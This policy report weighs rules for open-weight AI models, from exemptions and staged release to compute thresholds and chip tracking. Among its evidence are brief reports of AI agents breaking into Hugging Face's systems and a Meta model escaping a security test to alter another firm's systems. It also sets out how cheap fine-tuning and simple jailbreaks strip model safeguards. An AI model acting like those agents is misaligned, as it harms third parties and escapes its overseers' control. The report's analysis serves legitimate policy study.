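### Researchers and defenders

Researchers who have a model's weights can watch the numbers inside it as it works, change some of them to see what happens, and retrain the model to test whether its safeguards survive. With a hosted model, they see only the text that goes in and comes out. AISI, which does not campaign for open weights, says that some of its own safety research needs them.

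Outside researchers have also corrected the developers of safeguards. They needed the model weights to show how quickly hostile fine-tuning breaks supposedly durable defences, and TamperBench's comparison would have been impossible with only chat access.

Defenders make a similar case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. A company under attack may not want to send details of its network to another company, especially one whose agents are attacking it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

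The critic Papadatos calls this overstated. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot, so giving both the same model helps the gang more. This is less true of large software companies, which can repair their products quickly.

The signers are right that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), for example, cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. But that was an old model, and a company that offers such a service can inspect the examples and refuse them. In more recent tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the Claude models they tested. Anthropic was testing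 its own models, and the June jailbreak shows that its safeguards can fail, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

The best reply to the research argument is that a developer can give weights to some people without releasing them to everyone. It could let approved researchers work on the model inside its own offices, and a law could require this. Approved defenders could use a hosted version, as they did with Mythos Preview. Many studies also do not need the newest model, because methods for looking inside a large network can usually be tested on last year's models.

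Giving approved researchers access would preserve much of the benefit, but a company that chooses its own researchers can leave out its critics, so somebody independent would need to choose them. Approval also takes time and contacts, which a large bank has but a small charity or a doctoral student in Nairobi may not. Restricting open weights would be a real loss for people without them, though its size is hard to estimate because nobody can count the faults they would have found.

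### Models that nobody can switch off

A hospital or tax office outside the United States that had built its work around Fable would have lost access to it for 18 days in June, with no vote on the decision and no way to appeal. Before then, a foreign government that worried about losing access this way could seem paranoid. After what happened to Fable, Willison thought it was reasonable to fear that the US government might restrict open models too.

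The argument from dependence is that a country or firm needs some AI that no outsider can withdraw, and that restricting open weights would take this away because only weights on its own machines can provide it. AISI makes a milder version of this argument, listing among the benefits of open models that providers cannot change or discontinue them once they are in use.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, applies the argument to poorer countries. He cites a count of the cloud regions where companies rent out AI chips. Only 30 countries had any, and the United States and China together had 49, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. The United States also held about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters. A country without this computing power cannot train a frontier model, so it can only rent one from abroad or download one and adapt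 it.

He goes on to argue that restriction without an alternative would move risk around without reducing it. People would turn to unofficial copies, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules, where officials would see less of what they did. This is the paradox in his title. His argument is conceptual, and he draws his evidence from related cases rather than measuring anything himself. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months, and 69% of organisations in a survey suspected or knew that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade rules about AI, but not how many would evade a rule on open weights, or whether the harm would be greater than if the weights had been free to everyone.

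Some of the most attractive examples of independence would survive a restriction on frontier models. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with their communities, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that fits on a phone. These models are far from the frontier, and a well-drafted law would not threaten them.

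As insurance against a shutdown, a government needs only a model good enough to keep essential services running, not the best in the world. It can already download one, and no new law could take away its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open weights therefore reduce dependence, but they don't end it. The copy will age, and a country that relies on the next free release depends on the goodwill of Moonshot or Beijing. It will also need chips and, for a model this large, a data centre full of them.

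The remaining part of the argument is a conflict that better drafting can't remove. The June letter worked because somebody could switch Fable off, and regulators want the same power over dangerous models. Washington can't cut off a ministry in Brasília that holds a model's weights, but it can't cut off a criminal gang that holds them either. People who trust the American government to use this power well will mind the conflict less than those who have just watched the government use it.

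Gomes tries to resolve the conflict by building the controls into the chips, under rules that a group of countries would set together so that no single government was in charge. Such chips are not yet in general use, and older ones without the controls would keep running for years. One of his rules would also tie the most capable models to approved installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. A developer could hardly obey that rule and also publish weights for anyone to download, so although Gomes defends openness, his proposal would still limit copying of the most capable models.

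## Rules for open weights: exemption, equal treatment or prohibition

Governments have mostly exempted open weights from their AI rules or promoted them. Newer proposals would test capable open models the same way as hosted ones, release them in stages, or restrict them by country of origin. All of these approaches face the same conflict, because an exemption leaves unregulated the models that nobody can recall after release, while a rule written for hosted models may require things that the developer of an open model can't do.

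### Exemptions

The EU's AI Act has the most developed exemption. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) describes full or partial relief for models built for research or released under a free and open-source licence. The exemption mainly spares open-source developers from preparing technical documentation. They must still respect copyright, and they lose the exemption altogether if their model poses systemic risk. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) accordingly applies its safety chapters to all systemic-risk models, including open ones.

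Heron would therefore get no exemption in Europe, because a frontier model is well above the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. The company could publish the weights without approval, but it would have the same duties as for a hosted model. Özcan and colleagues note that the final Code says open models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model. An open-weight developer can do all three, and Mistral reportedly committed to the Code.

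The EU's rules are weak on altered copies of models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the most worrying copies usually have no new developer whom the AI Office could hold responsible.

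The United States also exempted open weights in its first attempt to control model weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule also exempted closed models no more powerful than the best open one.

The exemption made some sense, since there is little point in licensing the export of a file that anyone can download. But it also meant that a company could exempt its model from the rule by publishing the weights, which it could never undo. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule, so nobody learned whether a company would publish a model to avoid it.

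The August 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models has a similar gap. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that it exempts open-weight models made by US companies. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says the exemption seems to cover Chinese models too, and attributes it partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things outsiders did not know.

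MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a hosted model, reached the internet during a security test because the testing company had made a setup mistake. The model then altered another firm's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after making the model publicly available. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the reports about the framework are right, the government's review could cover version 1.1, which Meta can switch off, but exclude version 1.2, which Meta could not switch off after publishing the weights.

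### Support, with and without conditions

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended that officials collect evidence about the risks and prepare to act if that evidence became strong enough. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 are close to the kind of evidence collection it proposed.

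Those tests also show the limits of monitoring. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. If the testers had found something much worse, officials could have warned power companies and banks, but they had no obvious way to stop a Chinese company from releasing the weights.

Some legislators now want to promote American open models as well as tolerate them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority or it will leave the field to China. Such a policy could give ordinary businesses a better-protected model to build on,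 but it would do much less to stop criminals, who would choose whichever model was most useful for an attack.

The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would let them cooperate against security threats without being sued for collusion. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) supports granting it only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would not protect anyone from liability for harm caused by a published model.

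This bargain is attractive because it requires nothing of a small developer that doesn't want the legal protection. It would also give programmers a reason to plan around American models, which now appear irregularly. But a company that fears distillation may not want to publish its weights, so it would have little reason to make its model safe enough to pass the evaluator's tests. Congress would have to decide whether a company whose models kept failing could keep its safe harbour.

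The bargain also leaves the main gap open, because developers that have no use for antitrust protection could keep publishing weights without any evaluation. This may be true of most developers that publish weights.

### The same tests for open and hosted models

In July 2026, after critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban its open competitors, the company published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and regarded models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or hosted, to go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

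Amodei accepts that open models may be riskier, but he wants each model tested to establish how much this matters. He mentions research on training a model in separable parts, which might eventually make open weights safer. He worries most about biology, where he thinks an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while the defence took years.

The proposal suits Anthropic's business, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) showed in reporting the accusations against the company. Five days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that David Sacks objected that more scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Within days, OpenAI signed the industry letter defending open weights, so its position is unclear.

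Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, was not persuaded by Amodei's denial. He wrote in the rest of the headline that the company just wants to ban "everything that makes them good". Much of his argument concerns distillation, which Amodei also wants the government to stop. Masnick sees it as learning from another model's answers, much as the laboratories' own models learned from other people's books, and thinks it absurd to call this theft. He also expects restrictions to push programmers to build on foreign tools, just as an earlier generation built the internet on the open operating system Linux.

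His point about distillation is a fair criticism of Anthropic, which paid a large settlement over pirated books, but it isn't an argument against safety tests. A government could leave distillation unrestricted and still require developers to test whether their models can help someone build a weapon.

The cost of the tests is a better reason to worry about equal treatment. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, observes that a rich laboratory can bear this cost more easily than a small open-source team. A $1 million repeat of OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss would add about 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run but double the cost of a $1 million one. An exemption for less capable models would solve most of this problem, although the law firm adds that AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone.

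Some American bills treat open and closed releases alike. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) defined deploying a model to include releasing it as open source. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) did the same for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Legisletter's summary of that bill, *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy such a system unless its developer complied with a new evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, and the penalty was $1 million a day. An open-weight developer could submit its model for evaluation as easily as any other company.

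Testing a model has little effect if its developer can release it even when it fails. MacCarthy accepts this and wants the government to ban models that fail. He argues that the ban would be enforceable because people usually get weights from a website such as Hugging Face, or use them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares the ban to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

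MacCarthy probably underestimates how easily a determined group could find a copy elsewhere. But a ban that made American cloud companies refuse to run the largest models would make misuse harder, though it would work much less well for a model that fits on a laptop. Amodei and MacCarthy both say that effective testing would need China's cooperation. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to pass the tests, partly to encourage China to agree.

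### Opening a model in stages

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. A developer could first give a few outside testers access, then offer the model as a hosted service, and finally publish the weights if nothing alarming turned up.

Proponents of a common standard give two reasons for it. First, one rule for all open weights would make little sense because the models vary so much in size. Among the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others. Second, one company may judge a model too dangerous to open while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. Meta, for instance, released its most advanced models that year without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

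Staged release would suit some of the people whom hosted models serve badly. Mishcon de Reya points out that hosted models regularly refuse to help the security specialists whom companies hire to attack their own systems, even when the specialists have written permission. They can do some of this work reliably only with open weights. The firm would prefer tiered access, with "real accountability attached", to a choice between unrestricted weights and a service that can change without notice.

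The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a strong licence does. If a law required evidence of safety before publication, somebody would have to judge that evidence, and a developer might wait indefinitely. The stages work only while the weights are private. A three-month hosted trial can reveal faults that people find in that time, but it can't reveal what an attacker will manage after a year with the weights.

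### Restricting Chinese models

The Trump administration seriously considered restricting models by origin after Kimi K3 appeared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the government could sanction overseas developers whose models were "stealing from our great companies", by which he meant distillation. According to MacCarthy, some officials also suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models.

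Such a rule would serve some purposes much better than others. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones, and says that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. Those would be sensible reasons to keep such a model out of a government office or a power company. Sanctions might also discourage distillation, if officials could prove that it had happened.

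Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do very little about misuse, because criminals in the United States and abroad could still download the weights. Amodei argued that a ban would protect companies like his own from competition but would not protect the public from attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. His argument is more credible because his company would have gained customers from the ban.

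Export law has a similar limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints, and a published file is a poor one.

### When a licence amounts to a ban

A regulator can refuse to license some open models without banning open weights altogether. Suppose a company trained a model as large as Heron that could not help anyone with weapons or hacking, however they retrained it. If the law still stopped the company from publishing the weights, because the company could not monitor users or switch off their copies, it would effectively ban open weights. If the law allowed the harmless model but not Heron, it would be restricting dangerous models rather than open weights in general.

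Legislators can create such a ban by accident. SB 1000, a 2026 California bill on generative AI, would require developers that license their systems to others to include a contract term requiring that the systems stay compliant, and it has a clause on revoking the licence. A coalition including GitHub, the code-sharing website, objected publicly because open-source licences normally let people keep using what they have downloaded. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary on the bill, presents the revocation clause as less alarming than its critics do. It gives more weight to the risk that websites hosting models would respond to the penalties by filtering uploads or blocking Californians.

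Careful drafting can solve part of the problem. A law can require a developer to shut down only the copies it controls, and to test a model thoroughly before publication instead of monitoring it afterwards. Senator Cantwell's plan for separate open-source standards would allow such rules.

Writing a safety standard that treats open and hosted models fairly is harder. Testing every model with its safeguards on would be too lenient with open models, because users can remove the safeguards, while testing every model with them off would be too strict with hosted ones. Examiners should test each model in the form an attacker could get, which for an open model means after hostile fine-tuning.

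But today's safeguards rarely survive that treatment, so an open model would pass only if it lacked the dangerous ability to begin with. The standard would then limit how capable an open model can be. Many useful models would fall within that limit now. If hacking ability continues to rise along with programming ability, most leading models may soon exceed it, and the rule could become a ban on open frontier models without any change in its wording. Better safeguards or defences would delay this, but only if the regulator adjusted the standard to reflect them.

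A licence that amounts to a ban would also be harder to defend in court, because a company that can publish nothing has a stronger complaint than one that can still publish harmless models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any law licensing weights include the constitutional protections for speech.

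### What SB 1047 required

The final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 gives less support than many critics claimed for their belief that the bill would end open release, though they had identified a real problem. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for example, warned in August 2024 that the bill's "kill switch" would make programmers hesitate to build on a model that might disappear.

The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, which excluded almost every open model of 2024. Developers had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. An earlier version defined this more broadly, but the final definition covered only training and the models and altered copies "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights therefore did not have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers.

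The duties before release were more difficult for open models. A developer had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and could not make the model available if the risk was unreasonable.

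These duties also covered altered copies. Someone who fine-tuned the model became responsible for the result only after spending at least $10 million and using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Below that threshold, the new version still counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer had a duty to take reasonable care over it. Removing safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so that duty would have applied to practically every dangerous copy.

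The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that their models would cause no harm. Harm counted only if the model had materially contributed to it beyond what people could readily learn from public sources. A developer would have had a good defence if it had fine-tuned its own model for attacks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later, and found no serious danger. OpenAI could very probably have published gpt-oss under the bill, even if the model had been large enough to be covered.

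Heron might well have failed because of its result in the power station test. The company could probably have sold access to Heron with strong filters, but it could not safely have published the weights until it had shown that attackers would gain little from them.

By the test of the harmless model, SB 1047 restricted the publication of dangerous models' weights rather than banning open weights altogether. But developers could not predict where the line fell, because no court had decided what reasonable care meant for a model that strangers could retrain. The maximum fine for a first serious violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, so a company might have kept a fairly safe model private just to avoid the legal risk.

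### The SAFE AI Act draft

The same question matters more under the SAFE AI Act, because it adds federal testers, binding standards and a new form of liability. Neither the summary by Hashim and colleagues nor the statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office discusses open weights. Going by their descriptions, the main provisions would affect an open-weight developer in quite different ways.

Testing before deployment would not alone prevent open release, since government evaluators could examine Heron before its weights were released just as they would before it went on sale. The federal safety standards would matter more. A requirement that developers remain able to withdraw their models would rule out open release, while a limit on how dangerous a model could be after fine-tuning would set a ceiling on ability like the one described above.

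Under the emergency power, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop distributing its weights, and perhaps order websites and cloud companies to stop hosting them. The developer would not break the law by failing to recall private copies, unless the law required it to stop every copy.

The liability provision is the one most likely to end open release. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company while trying to finish a harmless task. A company that hosts a model can watch for such actions and charge its customers enough to cover the risk.

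For example, a model might be downloaded 3 million times a month, roughly as often as gpt-oss-120b was. If one download in 100,000 led to an accident that cost $100,000, there would be 30 accidents a month and $3 million in damages. A hosted service could easily cover that by adding a dollar per download to its price. But the developer of a free model has no price to raise, may never learn who its users are, and couldn't stop the next accident, so its lawyers would probably tell it to stop publishing.

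The developer's exposure therefore depends heavily on whether the liability covers copies that other people have altered, and on what counts as unintended. If a user removes Heron's safeguards and tells it to attack a bank, the user intended the attack and the developer may not be liable. If the altered model then attacks a second bank without being told to, a court would have to decide whose mistake that was. According to Mishcon de Reya's analysis, there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent when its published weights make a large attack possible.

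So critics would be right to fear the liability provision if it made developers liable for every altered copy of their models. The other provisions would end open release only if the standards required developers to control their models after publication. Congress could narrow the liability without exempting open weights. For example, it could protect a developer that tested its model with hostile fine-tuning, gave the results to the government and published only after passing. Anyone who then removed the safeguards would be responsible for the result. That would be close to the staged release that Özcan and colleagues want. But the victims of an accident might then have nobody to sue except an anonymous user with no money.

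### Heron under each rule

Suppose the company behind Heron now wants to publish the weights on 1 April 2027. In June, a researcher finds that a cheaply altered copy can break into real power stations. The table shows what each kind of rule would do before publication and after the discovery.

| Rule | Before 1 April | After the discovery in June |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The company publishes without any review | Officials can only ask websites to remove the files |
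| Support and monitoring | Officials may test Heron, but the company can publish whatever they find | Officials warn power companies, perhaps with test results to guide repairs |
| Equal treatment | Heron must pass tests after hostile fine-tuning; if it fails, the company can only host it | If Heron passed by mistake, officials can act against websites and cloud companies but not private copies |
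| Staged release | Outside testers get access first, then paying users; the weights stay private | The company withdraws or repairs the hosted model and delays publication |
| Antitrust safe harbour | A company that claims it publishes only after an independent evaluation; others publish freely | The evaluator may be stricter with the next model |
| Restriction by origin | An American Heron is unaffected; American firms may not use a Chinese one | Attackers can use either |
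| Prohibition | The company can only host Heron | The company switches off access |

Prohibition and staged release give the best protection in June, but in this example the researcher happened to find the weakness early. If the researcher found it a year after launch, a company that had published the weights after a successful six-month trial would be in the same position as one that had published them on the first day. Under a prohibition, the company could still switch Heron off, but everyone would have gone without the weights for that year.

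Equal treatment would work about as well if the examiners tried the same alteration as the researcher. They might have tried it, since they already knew from the company's own test that power stations were a concern. The result would depend on their skill and budget, as it would with any licence for hosted models.

Unless Chinese developers also withheld their weights, even the strictest of these rules might protect power companies only until autumn 2027, when a Chinese open model could match Heron at hacking.

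## Compute thresholds and the tracking of chips

Most frontier laws use a training compute threshold to define which developers they cover. Officials can also track chips and training runs to find developers who evade the law. This tracking has to work even when companies lie, whereas a threshold only has to be clear enough for an honest company to know whether it applies.

### Six operations per weight

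A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it:

training compute in FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads in training. To make its prediction for each token, the model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the estimate counts only these active weights.

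Suppose a model has 200 billion active weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold in the New York and California laws. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but neither state's law would cover the model. If the developer doubled both the weights and the tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the states' threshold.

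Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. This makes it hard for officials to regulate dangerous abilities directly, as they would prefer. The amount of compute is known before training, and it has been a fair guide to ability. GPT-4, for example, took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. A threshold also exempts small developers, and the few companies that can afford a frontier training run do only one or two a year.

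### The same ability for less compute

A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to ability every year. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that better methods make computing 2.8 times as effective each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ a year later and fall below the EU's threshold in early 2029. If a model needs twice the American threshold today, an equally capable one could be trained below the threshold in about eight months.

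The real rate may now be higher. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* calculated in November that the prediction errors of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of that, so the result does not give a new efficiency figure. But if training methods became ten times more efficient in a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall from the American threshold to the European one in that time.

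Legislators could adjust the threshold, but they would have to choose between two purposes that no single number can serve for long. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they keep covering only the few largest models. Someone who worries about a particular ability, such as breaking into power stations, needs the threshold to fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. If the compute required fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, the American threshold would have to drop to about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, which would cover a great many harmless models.

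Developers can also get under a threshold without waiting. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites earlier research that lists four ways to do so: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model runs.

Distillation has a similar effect. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the American threshold. A law could add the stronger model's compute to the total, but a company that had copied a rival's model without permission would be unlikely to report that compute.

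Later-stage training complicates the count, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate attempts at a task before it can learn from them. If the 200-billion-weight model generated 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on all of them, generating them would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on them 6 × 10²⁴, which together would add a third to the original total. New York counts later fine-tuning by the developer, but a regulator would still have to decide whether generating the attempts counts as training.

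Compute used while a model runs is harder to cover with a threshold. Ansari suggests that an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ when it reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. None of the three regimes he compares, in the EU, the United States and Britain, imposes duties based on this kind of compute.

A compute threshold for running a model would mostly cover harmless use and could miss an attacker. The example model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token. A popular service that wrote a trillion tokens a day, mostly for homework help and emails, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months. An attacker who had the model reason for 10 million tokens about one company's network would use only 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single fast chip could perform in a little over an hour.

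### Revenue, tests and perplexity

FRONTIER's higher tiers use a developer's revenue and spending as well as compute. Accountants already audit revenue, and a company can't reduce it with a cleverer training method. Revenue is a good indicator of which developers can afford an expensive audit, but it doesn't measure danger well, because a well-funded laboratory with an excellent model and no product has no revenue.

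Capability tests measure what legislators care about, but they require at least a partly trained model, so they come too late to help decide whether a company should secure its data centre before training. Someone also has to choose which of many thousands of models to test. The EU's combination of a compute threshold with a power to designate smaller models is a reasonable compromise.

At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI issued what Hashim and colleagues describe as a call for standards to keep people in control. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to AI's abilities and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested defining the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The idea came from Jakub Pachocki,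 OpenAI's chief scientist. A perplexity of six means that a model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

Perplexity has one advantage over compute as a threshold. It measures the result of training, so a more efficient method does not help a developer avoid the threshold. But perplexity changes very little as models improve. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues used, raising training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers perplexity only from about 6.3 to 6.0, so officials would have to measure it precisely, on text that no developer had seen.

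Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but these objections do not depend on trusting it. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so a company near the limit would naturally invest in it. A company that wanted a worse score could also exclude text resembling the test from its training data.

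Compute is therefore still the best way to decide who must report and submit to testing, provided the regulator can also apply these requirements to specific models below the threshold. It is a poor way to decide which models may be released. Ansari similarly considers thresholds useful for a first screening but insufficient on their own. Perplexity might give early warning that a model is more capable than its training compute suggested.

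### 32,000 chips for 90 days

Only the developer knows a model's size and how much text it was trained on, but outsiders can estimate the total number of operations in a training run from the hardware. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second is idle much of the time while data reaches it, so it is reasonable to assume that it averages 40% of its full speed. At that rate, one chip would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips. Chips two and a half times as fast would reduce that to about 13,000. A company willing to wait a year would need about 8,000 of the slower chips.

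A cluster of 32,000 chips is hard to hide because it would draw 45 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. The chip supply chain is also highly concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps have only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The simplest form of tracking is a training-run report, in which a developer notifies the government before a large run. Belfield suggests that this could grow into a required risk assessment and eventually into approval of each run. Reporting costs little, but officials learn only what the developer chooses to tell them.

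Customer checks can help find developers who don't report. A cloud company would have to verify the identities of its largest customers, as a bank does. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour is nearly $140 million, so no cloud company could overlook such a customer. But the customer might be a front for somebody else, or might split the work among several providers. Ansari adds that these checks work much better for large customers with long training jobs than for the many small automated requests that a finished model receives.

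With a chip registry, every advanced chip would have a unique number, and its owner would record each sale. Inspectors could then check a sample. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing, an inspector who looked for 50 chosen at random would have a 99.5% chance of finding that at least one was missing.

A trusted server can check a chip's location without anyone visiting it. The server sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message from Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach Guangzhou and come back. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Guangzhou, unless somebody has extracted its key. The check does not reveal who is using the chip, so chips in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting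 them over the internet.

### Reporting rules and export controls before 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, describe their security measures and share the results of safety tests. The requirement lasted a little over a year. Owners also had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 chips of the kind in the example. The 32,000-chip cluster would have been below that threshold, but its owner would still have had to report the training run.

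President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield wrote that before such rules, governments usually learned of a new model when the company announced it. Federal officials are now largely back in that position. The state laws do not change this, because they require a report on a model at release but no notice of a training run.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. The rule would not have applied to American customers, so a domestic licensing office would have learned little from it.

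Chip export controls have lasted much longer. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025, when he said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in return for a 25% cut. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) noted that this came as the Justice Department announced a smuggling case involving the same chip. The accused had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", according to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). Two months later Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China under the new policy, an official told Congress (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

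Enforcement has increased but has not stopped the illegal trade. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for illegal shipments of chip technology to China. The largest it described was $252 million, for Applied Materials, which had shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary. Such fines can deter a company with an American business to protect, but they do much less to deter a front company that can close and reopen under another name.

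### The Megaspeed affair

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power for AI, is the best recent test of whether anyone can keep track of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials noticed that the volume of chips it imported did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. This comparison is the simplest form of compute tracking, and it succeeded in raising suspicion.

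The response was slow. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the investigation began in 2024. Officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Prosecutors did not unseal an indictment setting out Megaspeed's alleged part in the smuggling until 8 December 2026. In the roughly two years from first suspicion to indictment, someone with enough diverted chips could have completed eight 90-day training runs in a row.

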